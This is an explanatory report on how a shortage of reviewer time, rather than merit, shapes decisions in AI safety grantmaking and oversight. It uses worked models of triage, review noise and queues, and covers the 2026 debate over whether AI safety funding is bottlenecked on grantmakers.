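# When reviewer capacity, not merit, decides outcomes in AI safety oversight

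## What does it mean for reviewer capacity to set the bar?

Much of AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, depends on people's judgment. Grantmakers choose which research to fund. Auditors test powerful AI models for dangerous abilities, paid raters compare models' answers, and staff at companies and agencies read incident reports. When there is more to judge than skilled reviewers have time for, the fate of a proposal, model or report can depend on whether a reviewer was available, and its quality may matter less than it should. Scientific journals and drug regulators have had the same problem for longer.

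Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ran into this problem in an occasional grants programme that he and a group of donors fund. In *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024), he told rejected applicants that he had been unable to fully evaluate several proposals on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and had passed on them. He referred those applicants to a grants programme at OpenAI. Whether any of them deserved the money is unknown. They might have lost anyway, since Alexander had mostly wanted to stay out of alignment that round and attributed most of his rejections to a lack of funds. But if one of them would have won after a full evaluation, it lost for lack of reviewer capacity, and neither Alexander nor the applicant can find out whether that happened.

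In the same round, a lack of expertise also worked in an applicant's favour. Alexander gave $20,000 to an inventor of anti-mosquito drones although his evaluators did not know enough about drones to check the calculations. He made an exception to his rule on alignment for a $40,000 grant to support a workshop's participants, partly because they might pass the money on to promising projects and save him from picking the projects himself.

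### The terms

*Reviewer capacity* is the hours of competent judgement available in a period, or the number of cases those hours can cover. If reviewers have H hours and a proper review takes h hours, they can cover H/h cases. When more cases than that arrive, some get a hurried review or none.

Reviewer capacity depends on competence as well as hours. Alexander received 656 applications in his first round, which he describes in *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, and everyone told him to answer within a month or two. One person working full time for two months has about 350 hours, or roughly half an hour per application. He recruited outside experts, including five people to judge the biology proposals. Their opinions correlated with one another at 0.55, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. His own guesses correlated with theirs at 0.15. Experts can agree and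 still be wrong, but the gap suggests that more of Alexander's own time would have added little capacity in biology.

The *merit bar* is the quality a case would need to pass if reviewers examined every case properly. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large philanthropic funder of AI safety, came close to stating one in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance. It set no minimum or maximum number of grants and intended to fund any application above its general bar for the programme. It also warned that it might have to stop taking submissions if it lacked the staff to evaluate them properly, and in January 2026 it closed the call and moved staff time to other work.

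The *capacity bar* is the standard that results when reviewers lack the time to apply the merit bar. It can be higher than the merit bar, as when a funder refuses everything it is unsure about, or lower, as it may have been for the drones. Often it is distorted, because hurried reviewers judge by whatever is quick to check. Alexander relied on other funders' approval, then on credentials, then on his own prejudices about which kinds of project never work. He observed that a fixed rule could replace a funder who relied only on prestige and endorsements.

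Whether the bar rises or falls depends largely on the *default outcome*, which is what happens to a case that nobody reviews. For most grants the default is rejection, while in many regulatory systems it is approval or no action. Most overloaded reviewers also use *triage*, a quick first sort that decides which cases get a full review. Under a heavy load, triage may be the only look a case gets.

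Reviewers make a *false rejection* when they turn away a case above the merit bar, and a *false approval* when they pass one below it. Reviewers with plenty of time still make both through misjudgment, but a shortage of time adds more of whichever mistake the default for unread cases produces. A funder that rejects unread proposals makes more false rejections, and an agency that lets unread cases through makes more false approvals.

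### Four limits that look the same from outside

Rejected applicants usually cannot tell why they were turned down. The proposal may not have been worth funding, or there may have been too little money, too few places or too little reviewer time. Several of these reasons can apply in a single round. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Alexander reported 654 applications and 42 grants. He wrote that many of the other 612 had great ideas that he could not fund, sometimes because he could not evaluate them deeply enough, sometimes because of conflicts of interest and sometimes because the money ran out. He did not say how many were rejected for each reason.

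A shortage of reviewer time also tends to go unnoticed, because explaining a refusal takes time too. Coefficient Giving told applicants that it would not give feedback on most initial submissions, so that it could spend its limited capacity on the most promising ones.

The economist Dani Rodrik faced a similar problem when advising poor countries, where almost everything seems to hold back growth at once. With Ricardo Hausmann and Andres Velasco, he developed "growth diagnostics", which starts from the idea that some constraints bind more than others and that it makes sense to find the most serious one. A constraint binds if loosening it changes the result. So the way to tell the four limits apart is to ask what would happen if someone added money, places or reviewers and changed nothing else. The answers below assume a grant programme or something like it, where the default is rejection.

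| What is short | Add money for awards | Add places | Add reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | More awards, to proposals that reviewers already rate above the bar | No change | Better choices, same number of awards |
| Places | No change, unless the money can buy places | More acceptances, from a reserve list of good cases | Better choices, same number of acceptances |
| Good proposals | Money sits unspent or goes to proposals below the bar | Places stay empty or go to weaker cases | Faster answers, few extra acceptances |
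| Reviewer time | Money sits unspent or goes to applicants who need little checking | Places stay empty or go to applicants who need little checking | More good cases pass, including some from unknown applicants |

"Places" covers anything with a fixed number of slots, such as desks in a fellowship or talks at a conference, though people dispute whether space limits conference acceptances.

Unspent money fits two rows of the table, and most of the disagreement arises here. A funder with cash left over may have run out of good proposals, or may not have enough reviewers to find them. Adding reviewers would show which explanation is right. A cheaper test would be to fully review a random sample of the proposals rejected at triage. If almost none pass, good proposals are scarce, but if a fair number do, reviewer time was the limit.

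Money can ease a shortage of reviewers if it pays for salaries, but not if it pays for awards. The best measurement of this comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new drugs before companies may sell them. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that when the FDA had 100 more staff, it finished reviews about 3.3 months sooner. How much the agency could spend on staff seemed to matter much more than whether drug companies' fees supplied the money. This is good evidence that adding reviewers reduces delays, but faster decisions are not necessarily more accurate. The other entries in the table rest more on reasoning than on measurement.

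Where the default is approval, the last entry in the table is reversed. Adding reviewers then reduces the number of passes, because they catch cases that would otherwise have gone through unread. A change in the acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence by itself of whether review has improved.

In practice, reviewer capacity is one of several limits on funding. In 2026, a commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* asked why several well-regarded AI safety groups still lacked money if funders had so much. Muehlhauser, who works at Coefficient Giving, replied that some groups want a wider mix of donors, and money from other donors is scarcer. He wrote that some could put more money to good use, but not good enough to meet his organisation's bar, and that others were waiting in a queue his staff would not reach soon. All these groups look underfunded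 to an outsider, but only those in the queue lack funding because of a shortage of reviewers.

### The 2019 argument about vetting

*EA is vetting-constrained*, a 2019 post on the effective altruism (EA) forum, is an early and clear statement of the problem. EA is a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and AI safety is one of its causes. The author posted anonymously to avoid hurting the chances of projects that might need money from the funders the post criticizes.

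The post's author begins by asking why young organisations were not getting funded when EA had billions of dollars in aggregate and a surplus of talented people who could not find work in it. The author guessed that at least 10 to 20 such organisations would gladly use the money to employ these people, and personally knew at least five founders in this position.

The author offered two hypotheses. Under "high standards", grantmakers think the new organisations are not good enough and would do damage, perhaps to the prestige the movement needs to influence governments and universities. Under the "vetting bottleneck", grantmakers are too badly understaffed to assess the organisations in time, so they play safe and hold off, or fund somebody more established. In this report's terms, the question is whether a high merit bar or a capacity bar was turning these founders away. The author suspected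 a combination, and labelled the whole post a personal impression.

The evidence was mostly anecdotal. One startup reached the interview stage with a funder, was rejected, and pressed for feedback. The funder replied that it lacked the domain expertise to evaluate such projects and so relied more on the strength of references. Another startup approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which promised a decision in November, then in December, then after the holidays, and had still not decided when the author wrote. At one point it told the founders that it lacked the capacity to review their application sufficiently.

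The author also argued that payouts from EA Funds, which pools donations and regrants them, seemed to favour safe bets that needed little vetting. The author thought it would be surprising if every established organisation did more good with an extra dollar than every new one, especially as the established ones were the least short of money. A reader replied that the payout in question dated from August 2018 and that the two since then had included less established projects. Another noted that this shift followed a change of management at two of the funds, and suggested that the earlier caution had mostly reflected one person's lack of time, which would support the author's case.

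Still, this evidence is weak because the startups are unnamed, the author had ties to projects that needed funding, and people also say "we lack the capacity" to decline politely.

The replies from grantmakers are more informative, though they did not agree. The manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supports projects that build up the movement itself, had just run the fund's first open application round. It drew far fewer applications than expected, and there was time to spare for vetting. The fund supported roughly a quarter of the applications. About half seemed clearly below the bar, and the manager did not investigate them further. The remaining quarter felt borderline, and when the manager did look further, the first impression was confirmed. The manager concluded that this area lacked mentoring and outreach, and a year later reported that little had changed, with about 12 applications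 per cycle. This is close to the test described above, and it suggests a shortage of good proposals. But the evidence is weak because the numbers were tiny, the same person made and checked the initial judgments, and nobody went back to the half rejected in triage.

A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy called the vetting diagnosis "somewhat directionally correct" but not quite right. The grantmaker said funders had already picked the easy projects, and each further grant took more effort before they felt comfortable making it. Some of that effort went into vetting confusing cases or people they didn't know. The rest went into advising an inexperienced team, steering a project towards a better goal, or finding one in the first place. The grantmaker thought lowering the bar would be bad and wanted more experienced grantmakers and mentors.

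This complicates the four-way distinction. If a grantmaker's hours can turn a vague idea into a good proposal, then a shortage of those hours can appear as a shortage of good proposals. The Meta Fund's small pile of proposals and Open Philanthropy's heavy workload may both have come from having too few experienced people with time to help develop projects. Adding reviewers would then increase both the number of good proposals and the number that get a proper reading, but only if the new reviewers can advise as well as judge.

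Other replies disputed who counts as a reviewer. One commenter argued that the time of senior people with expertise and good judgement was scarcest. Because generalist grantmakers have to consult these people about ambitious alignment projects, the commenter said, hiring more generalists would help less than one might expect. Another replied that venture capitalists are rarely leading experts in the fields they invest in, and that many EA funders also rely largely on the strength of the founding team. The same staff would have quite different reviewer capacity under these two views.

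Another commenter observed that a vetting shortage depends on the standard, since no amount of vetting is enough for an arbitrarily high standard and none is needed for an arbitrarily low one. "Standards" can mean how good a project must be, which is the merit bar, or how sure the funder must be before acting, which sets h, the hours per case. A funder that demands twice the certainty may need far more than twice the hours, and can create a shortage without raising the merit bar.

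The author returned to the thread in 2021 after applying to the EA Meta Fund with an unusual project that they had given a 20% chance of success. The fund rejected it without explanation, and the author estimated that this gave them about 0.3 bits of information. That is correct, since an outcome with a probability of 80% carries log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits. The author could not tell from the rejection which of the four limits had applied.

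### Four places where this matters for AI safety

Grantmaking is the most familiar setting in which reviewer capacity sets the bar. By default, an unread proposal is rejected or waits a long time. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, recalls regularly seeing both happen to plausibly good proposals at Coefficient Giving, mostly because there weren't enough staff to evaluate them.

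In a model audit, specialists test a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) or check a developer's safety claims about it. Developers don't normally need an auditor's permission to release a model, so the default is release.

Human raters compare or score a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. A rater who runs short of time still enters a rating, and by default a hasty judgement counts as much as a careful one unless someone checks it.

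Incident reports describe harm or near misses involving AI systems already in use. If nobody reads a report, the default is no action, and the system keeps running unchanged.

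## How does a shortage of reviewer time change what passes?

Suppose a fund receives 1,000 proposals and has enough money for the 200 that are worth funding, of which 150 are from established applicants and 50 are from newcomers. Its reviewers have 600 hours, and a full review takes two hours and is always correct.

Reviewing everything would take 2,000 hours, so the reviewers can cover only 300 proposals. If they choose those 300 at random, they should find about 60 good ones, 45 from established applicants and 15 from newcomers. The fund backs all 60. Even if the reviewers judge every proposal they read correctly, the fund misses the other 140 good proposals, 70% of the total, because nobody reads them. The money that could have funded them goes unspent.

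### Adding a quick skim

Few funds would leave the choice to chance. Suppose the reviewers first skim all 1,000 proposals for 12 minutes each. The skim takes 200 hours and leaves 400, enough for 200 full reviews. The reviewers pass 70% of the good proposals from established applicants, 30% of the good ones from newcomers, and 80 bad proposals, which they reject after full review. The fund makes 120 awards, 105 to established applicants and 15 to newcomers.

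| How reviewers spend the 600 hours | Established applicants funded | Newcomers funded | Total | Newcomers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 full reviews at random | 45 | 15 | 60 | 25% |
| Skim that favours established applicants, then 200 full reviews | 105 | 15 | 120 | 12.5% |
| Skim that passes 60% of good proposals from each group, then 200 full reviews | 90 | 30 | 120 | 25% |
| Skim no better than chance, then 200 full reviews | 30 | 10 | 40 | 25% |

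The skim doubles the number of good proposals funded but halves newcomers' share of them. A good newcomer's chance stays at 30%, the same as in the random draw, while a good established applicant's chance rises from 30% to 70%. As the third row shows, a skim that was equally accurate for both groups would also fund 120 good proposals, but twice as many would come from newcomers.

In the last row, the skim takes as much time as 100 full reviews, so it is worthwhile only if more than 30% of the good proposals pass it.

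A skim could easily be less accurate for newcomers, because a reviewer can check a track record in 12 minutes but may need much longer to check an unfamiliar idea. *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (Cohen, Lipton and Mansour, 2019) studied a similar problem in hiring. It showed that when tests are noisier for one group than for another, an employer who gives both groups the same number of tests and applies the same rule to both will get different outcomes for the two groups.

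Correcting for this need not lower quality. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) proves a theorem about two-stage selection where one group's scores are noisier. A fairness rule at the first stage raises the quality of the final selection if that stage passes a small enough share of candidates, or more than half of them. The cutoff for a small enough share varies by case, so we can't tell from the theorem whether the invented fund, which passes 20%, would benefit.

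### Changing the default

Suppose instead that the 1,000 cases are products awaiting release, 800 of them below the merit bar, and that each is released unless a reviewer objects. Approvals no longer cost the reviewers' organisation any money. If the reviewers again fully review 300 cases chosen at random, they stop 240 bad products. The other 560 bad products pass, along with all 200 good ones. The result is 560 false approvals and no false rejections, compared with the fund's 140 false rejections and no false approvals.

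Triage does not help in this version. Suppose reviewers use the skim to pick out suspicious cases and can block a case only after a full review. Even if all 200 full reviews went to bad cases, they would stop 40 fewer than the 240 that random reading stops. Bad cases are so common here that reviewers hardly need help finding them, and the skim takes as much time as 100 full reviews. Triage is most useful when bad cases are rare. If only 50 of the 1,000 cases were bad, random reading would stop 15 of them, while a skim that flagged 70% of the bad cases would lead reviewers to 35.

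The default can also change whom reviewers look at. *Attention Discrimination* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2013) models a decision maker who knows an applicant's group and must decide how closely to read the application. Reading is most useful when it is likely to change the decision. When few applicants succeed, the decision maker therefore reads applications from groups they expect to be strong more closely, since the rest will probably fail anyway. This reverses when most applicants succeed, and the groups expected to be weak get the closer reading. Groups with a poor reputation lose in both settings, because they are neglected in the first and scrutinised more in the second. The paper's field experiments on job and housing applications found this reversal.

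### When reviewers make mistakes

Real reviewers disagree with each other, and the usual way to model this is to treat a score as quality plus noise. Let quality vary across proposals with a variance of 1, and let each review add independent noise with variance v. Averaging n reviews cuts the variance of the noise to v/n. If two separate panels each average n reviews of the same proposals, their averages have only quality in common, and the correlation between them is

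1 / (1 + v/n).

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) used this model in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* to simulate peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They set v at 2.45 so that the average scores of two panels, with three reviews each, correlate at 0.55. This matches the correlation that Cortes and Lawrence (2021) reported in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* for two committees in 2014. With one review per panel, the correlation falls to 0.29.

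The value of v is uncertain. Cortes and Lawrence fitted their own model to the individual scores and found noise about as large as the variation in quality, which makes v about 1. The formula then gives 0.75 for averages of three, well above what they observed. The gap may be because reviewers on the same panel influence one another, so averaging their scores removes less noise than the formula implies.

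Arbuzov and colleagues assume that a proper review takes two hours, as in the invented example, so their value of v can replace the example's perfect reviews. If reviewers read everything, 600 hours allows only 36 minutes per review. If noise variance is inversely proportional to reading time, a 36-minute review has 3.3 times the noise variance of a two-hour one. If quality and noise also both follow a bell curve and the fund backs the 200 highest scorers, the results are roughly as follows.

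| Reviews per proposal | Hours needed | Correlation between two panels | Good proposals funded | Bad proposals funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a lottery) | 0 | 0 | 40 | 160 |
| One of 36 minutes | 600 | 0.11 | 69 | 131 |
| One of two hours | 2,000 | 0.29 | 92 | 108 |
| Three of two hours | 6,000 | 0.55 | 119 | 81 |

When reviews are shorter, reviewers approve more bad proposals and reject more good ones. These errors rise together because the number of awards is fixed, so every bad proposal approved takes the place of a good one.

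The fund could instead keep its reviews at two hours, read 300 proposals chosen at random and back the best 60. It would then fund about 27 good proposals and 33 bad ones. If it spread the same hours over every proposal, it would fund two and a half times as many good ones, but also four times as many bad ones. That may be better if a bad grant only wastes money, but it could be worse if bad grants do harm.

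A fund without a fixed number of awards must also decide how far to trust a noisy score. If it gave every proposal a 36-minute review and funded all those that scored above the merit bar, it would approve about 390, 275 of them bad, because noise lifts many mediocre proposals over the bar. A more careful fund would approve a proposal only if its expected quality, given its score, was above the bar. It would approve about five proposals after 36-minute reviews and about 59 after two-hour reviews. Hurried reviews can therefore put the capacity bar far below or far above the merit bar, depending on how the fund handles its uncertainty.

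Noise in reviews matters most for cases near the acceptance threshold. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, where about a quarter of papers are accepted and each gets three reviews, a paper in the top 0.5% has a 98% chance of acceptance, while one ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% has a 74% chance. Raising that 74% to 90% takes eight reviews per paper, or nearly three times the reviewing hours. In *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues modelled authors who can resubmit rejected papers. They found that going beyond three reviews per paper rarely improved results, while small improvements in the quality of each review helped much more.

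Triage becomes riskier too, because a good case can get a bad score at the first stage and never reach the second. *Dynamic screening* (2022) proves that two noisy stages select worse than one when a small enough share of cases can pass, provided each stage does a non-trivial part of the screening. When a large enough share can pass, two stages with suitable thresholds select better than one.

It is less certain how quickly noise grows as reviewers get busier. In *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026) calculated that doubling the noise lowers the average quality of accepted papers by 22%. But they assumed that noise rises with workload, and in their main analysis it rises so steeply that reviewing a tenth fewer papers would cut it by more than half. Hurried reviews may be lenient as well as noisy. Cortes and Lawrence found that reviews submitted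 after the deadline were shorter, gave higher scores and expressed less confidence, though late reviewers may differ from punctual ones in other ways.

The example also assumes that the same 1,000 proposals arrive however accurate the reviews are. With perfect reviews, a bad proposal has no chance, so its author has little reason to send it. With 36-minute reviews of everything, it has a 16% chance, which is worth about $8,000 to someone asking for $50,000. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, modelled this response for journals. Less accurate review encourages authors to submit papers with weaker prospects, the extra submissions leave reviewers less time for each one, and accuracy falls again. Where this happens, the example understates the damage because it keeps the number of proposals fixed.

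The example's other simplifications could bias the result in either direction. In the example, all good proposals are equally good, all reviewers are interchangeable, and review cannot change a proposal's quality. In practice, an experienced grantmaker can sometimes turn a weak proposal into a strong one.

### The price of a reviewer hour

So far, every proposal has been the same size. When sizes differ, reviewers have a reason to skip some proposals regardless of their merit. The *value of a reviewer hour* is the value lost elsewhere when one more hour goes to a given case. It is zero when reviewers have time to spare and rises as they run short.

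Suppose a $1 million grant needs 40 hours of review and a $50,000 grant needs 10. Each hour of review then directs $25,000 in funding for the large grant and $5,000 for the small one. If an hour spent elsewhere would direct $10,000, the fund reads the large proposal and leaves the small one unread, even when both do the same good per dollar. The small proposal would be worth reading only if it needed no more than five hours of review or did at least twice as much good per dollar.

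Published estimates of how much money a grantmaker moves per hour vary widely. Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is $15,000 to $50,000 an hour. An older estimate, in *What's the median amount a grantmaker gives per year?*, put three large foundations at $1,000 to $3,000 an hour, but it counted all their staff. Both figures are averages of money moved. The value of an additional hour depends on how much good it would do, which could be quite different.

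Skipping small proposals is sensible when they do no more good per dollar than large ones but take more review time per dollar, and when reviewers use the saved hours on larger grants whose money would otherwise go unspent. The rejected applicant may have deserved funding, but the fund does more good overall with the staff it has.

The rule goes wrong when a fund counts the dollars it moves but ignores what they would have done otherwise. An adviser to donors makes this point in *some things i noticed while larping as a grantmaker*. Moving $1 million from a project at the fund's bar to one that does ten times as much good per dollar is worth $9 million, while moving it to one that does one and a half times as much good is worth $500,000.

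This can reverse the order of the two grants above. If the large grant is one and a half times as good as the bar and the small one is ten times as good, each of the 40 hours spent reviewing the large grant adds $12,500 of value, while each of the 10 hours spent on the small one adds $45,000. A fund that ranked proposals by size would review the large grant when it should have reviewed the small one.

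A fund that leaves small proposals unread has outcomes only for the large ones it funded, a problem statisticians call *selective labels*. If it underestimates small projects, it may never find out, because it has no results from them. And if newcomers tend to ask for less, the fund will pass over them more often, whether or not anyone intended it.

An hour of review that adds $10,000 of value costs far less than that in salary, so the fund should hire more reviewers if it can find competent ones. It could also spend less time on each small case. A commenter on the donor adviser's post pointed out that many promising early projects need only $5,000 or $10,000, and asked how to handle the overhead. The adviser replied that a funder should just fund a small project if it is in scope, looks great and is very unlikely to do worse than waste the money. The adviser also warned that being easy to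 exploit does harm beyond the lost money, and presented much of the post as reasoning rather than experience.

A shortage of reviewer time affects well-known applicants too, as Kuhle (2026) shows in *AI-Augmented Research* with a model of readers and scientific papers. Readers know each author's reputation, which is the probability that the author's paper is correct, and they can ignore a paper, check it or trust it unread. Suppose a reader gains 1 from using a correct paper and loses 2 from using an incorrect one. If the time needed to check a paper is worth 0.2, readers ignore authors with reputations below 0.2, check those between 0.2 and 0.9, and trust those above 0.9. If that time is worth 0.5, they check only those between 0.5 and 0.75.

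Readers now skip papers by an author with a reputation of 0.4, which they used to check, and trust an author at 0.8 without checking. Once the burden of checking exceeds two-thirds on the model's scale, they check nobody and go by reputation alone. A shortage of time can therefore lead readers to wrongly reject outsiders and wrongly approve insiders in the same set of papers. In the model, a check always finds the truth, but Kuhle notes that the range of authors worth checking still shrinks from both ends when checks miss some errors.

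### Waiting for a decision

Reviewers who refuse to skip cases or hurry them will build up a queue. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random, one reviewer or team takes them in order, and review times vary randomly around an average. The mean time from submission to decision is then

1 / (capacity − arrivals),

with both measured in cases per unit of time. A team that can handle 10 cases a week and receives 9 takes one week on average to reach a decision. If arrivals rise to 9.9, it takes 10 weeks. The number of cases waiting or under review grows from 9 to 99, although the workload has risen by only a tenth.

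The team still has more capacity than it needs on average, but it cannot save the idle hours of a quiet week for a busy one. As arrivals get closer to capacity, the team has fewer quiet weeks to catch up.

If arrivals exceed capacity, the average wait keeps growing. At 11 cases a week, the backlog grows by about 50 cases a year until applicants give up or somebody intervenes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where mistakes are very harmful, would cap reviewers' weekly hours. An institution with too many submissions must then ration them, for instance with quotas or lotteries, or accept a growing backlog. The argument for the cap is that people can see and contest a backlog or a quota, while a decline in review quality is easy to miss.

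In real queues, applications often come in waves around a deadline, staff take urgent cases first, and some applicants withdraw. Waits will therefore differ from the model's, but they still tend to lengthen sharply as a team approaches its limit. The effect on outcomes depends on what happens when a review is late. An applicant who needs funding by spring may have to treat a late answer as a rejection, but if cases pass automatically after a deadline, a long queue leads to approvals.

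Delay also gives reviewers a strong reason to hurry. If the team with 9.9 arrivals a week shortens each review by a tenth, its capacity rises to 11.1 reviews a week and the average wait falls from 10 weeks to about six days. The loss of accuracy looks minor by comparison, since with the noise figures used above, the correlation between two single reviews drops from 0.29 to 0.27. But when submissions rise again, the team will have reason to shorten its reviews again, and over several rounds it can drift from two-hour reviews to 36-minute ones without ever deciding to.

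## Is AI safety funding held back by a shortage of grantmakers?

People who have worked at the largest AI safety funder say a shortage of grantmakers is holding back funding. Hazell, who spent two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants full time. He expected them to direct more than $1 billion that year, up from hundreds of millions in 2025, or at least $22 million each at the midpoint of his range. He spent 20 minutes on the headcount and had low confidence in it. He got 70 to 90 when he also counted programme leaders and advisers.

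Luke Muehlhauser made the same case in May 2026 in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He expected Coefficient Giving to move about $1 billion into AI grants that year from Good Ventures, its main funding partner, plus additional money from dozens of other donors. He wrote that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker than planned, the millions of dollars that person would have moved usually sit in an account for another year.

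Unspent money alone doesn't prove a shortage of staff, and nobody knows how many of the plausible proposals that Hazell's team turned down or delayed would have passed a full review. Both men were also recruiting. Muehlhauser's post was a job ad, and Hazell, who was about to join another funder, ended his by urging readers to consider applying for grantmaking jobs. Coefficient Giving's own staffing decisions are better evidence than either man's post.

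### Why a funder with a growing budget closed a call

Hazell distinguishes passive from active grantmaking. In passive grantmaking, an applicant sends a proposal, and a grantmaker investigates it and writes a recommendation for senior staff. The grantmaker may also change the proposal, for instance by suggesting a larger budget or tying the second half of the money to milestones. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker starts from a gap in the field, designs a project to fill it, looks for a founder and helps them start. Muehlhauser's wish list included a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised auditors.

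According to Muehlhauser, active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications or renewing old grants. Coefficient Giving wanted to do more active grantmaking but didn't have the staff to also keep its open call on AI governance running, so it closed the call on 25 January 2026. It told applicants that it expected its giving in that area to keep growing in 2026, so a shortage of money can't explain the closure. A shortage of good proposals may explain part of it, since Muehlhauser wrote that many important gaps had drawn no good applications. But he also wrote that he would rather have had the staff to keep the call open.

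Funders sometimes close calls for reasons other than a staff shortage. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving closed a call for applications on AI for forecasting, and 18 days later announced that it was winding down its whole forecasting fund. More staff would probably not have saved that call. The funder also still takes some open applications. *Open call*, a listing by UC Santa Cruz's grants office, describes a Coefficient Giving programme for building up the field that accepts applications until further notice, including from individuals who want small grants.

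Whether the shift was wise depends on how well active grantmaking works, a question Aaron Scher raised in the comments on Muehlhauser's post. He thought Coefficient Giving had plenty of money and few strong applicants, in which case extra grantmakers help only if they can get good projects started, which he suspected is very hard. He also noted that nearly everyone thinks they need more capacity.

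The published evidence is limited. Hazell's best-known example is a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project whose first cohort had five fellows. It became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that now takes cohorts of about 100. This is a good argument for small, early, speculative grants, but the students thought of the project themselves. Muehlhauser reported strong success with active grantmaking but gave no figures, and Hazell said many of the most impressive results were too sensitive to describe.

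### Could the existing staff move the money faster?

Scott Alexander replied to Muehlhauser that Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could absorb an extra $10 million. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly gives away the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. SFF hires part-time "recommenders", sometimes including Alexander, who spend a month or two looking into applicants and direct millions of dollars. He argued that either this works and Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, or SFF is doing harm and should stop.

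Muehlhauser replied that a good group can be short of money for several reasons. For example, it may find new uses for money soon after receiving a grant, and his staff can't recheck every grantee every few months. Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) limited budget explains some of the puzzle, because even perfect grant choices could leave METR, Palisade, MATS and Tarbell wanting more money. In the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve recommenders account for $34.33 million, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share at 86%. The four organizations received recommendations for about $2.75 million between them, more than half of it in pledges to match other people's donations.

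The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders also work too fast to examine most applications closely. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described having well over 100 charities to judge. He read most applications once and looked at a few of the links. Some applicants also got a phone call of 30 to 60 minutes.

By 2026 the number of applications had grown to about 200. A recommender whom commenters call Zach wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* that SFF had promised 30 hours of work and had set aside one hour for glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring each. That is about 20 seconds per application. Zach thought they had read no application in full. The organiser replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50. Thirty hours would allow 36 minutes for each of those, the same as the hurried review in the worked example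 above, although Zach reported spending much longer than 30 hours.

Even so, Zach guessed that SFF's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. If that is roughly right, Alexander's dilemma leaves out the most likely case, in which quick part-time review is clearly worse than careful review but still clearly better than leaving the money unspent.

A commenter called Buhl asked why Coefficient Giving's staff didn't investigate grants less, since they seemed to spend a lot of time forming detailed views of each one. Hazell replied that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already asking for less rigour than a year earlier, though he admitted that this did not fully answer the question. Whether funders should investigate less depends largely on how much harm a bad grant does. Another commenter noted that legal and operating costs rise with the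 number of grants, however small each one is, which limits the savings from investigating less.

### Counting grantmakers and job applicants

Marcus Abramovitch tried to test the claim with arithmetic. He extrapolated from older estimates to about 1,400 full-time AI safety workers, took 50 as the number of grantmakers, and got 28 workers per grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten people, each grantmaker handles about three organisations, which he considered a light load. Many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and need no grants.

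A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posts as "cb" replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that renewing a grant can involve helping with strategy and key hires. cb thought it was better to compare with the number of people who *could* work on AI safety if someone funded them. Abramovitch was not convinced. He said that if there were one worker per grantmaker, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do something else, and that a surplus of money might itself be a reason for them to do direct work.

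His ratio counts only people already in the field, so it can't show who is missing. But it does make it harder to believe that existing grantees use up all the grantmakers' time. The case for a shortage then rests mostly on projects that don't yet have funding or don't yet exist, and Scher doubts that grantmakers can create them.

Commenters were angrier about hiring. Muehlhauser had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied, and he wrote that his organisation routinely hires fewer people than it plans to. When asked why it didn't hire the runner-up, he said that too few candidates meet its high standard and that managers' time is also scarce. In June a commenter posted the rejection email for these jobs, which mentioned more than 1,500 applications, and concluded that the bottleneck was imaginary.

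That doesn't follow, since 1,500 applicants may include very few good grantmakers, just as a large pile of proposals may include few good projects. But the email suggests that Coefficient Giving partly caused the shortage itself. It could have had more hours of judgement by accepting less experienced or less impressive people, but decided against it. Hazell, who did a lot of hiring there, thought the organisation had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly. One reason he gave for caution is that a busy manager can check a researcher's paper before it goes out but can't easily check a grantmaker's judgement.

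### In 2023 the complaint was about money

Three years earlier, the reported shortage was of money. The alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote in *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* (2023) that for years grantmakers had funded everything they found promising and had money left over, but that this had reversed within a month or two. He had heard that the Lightspeed Grants round had far more promising applicants than it could pay for, and that the Long-Term Future Fund, which was supporting his own work, could not afford all the grants it wanted to make.

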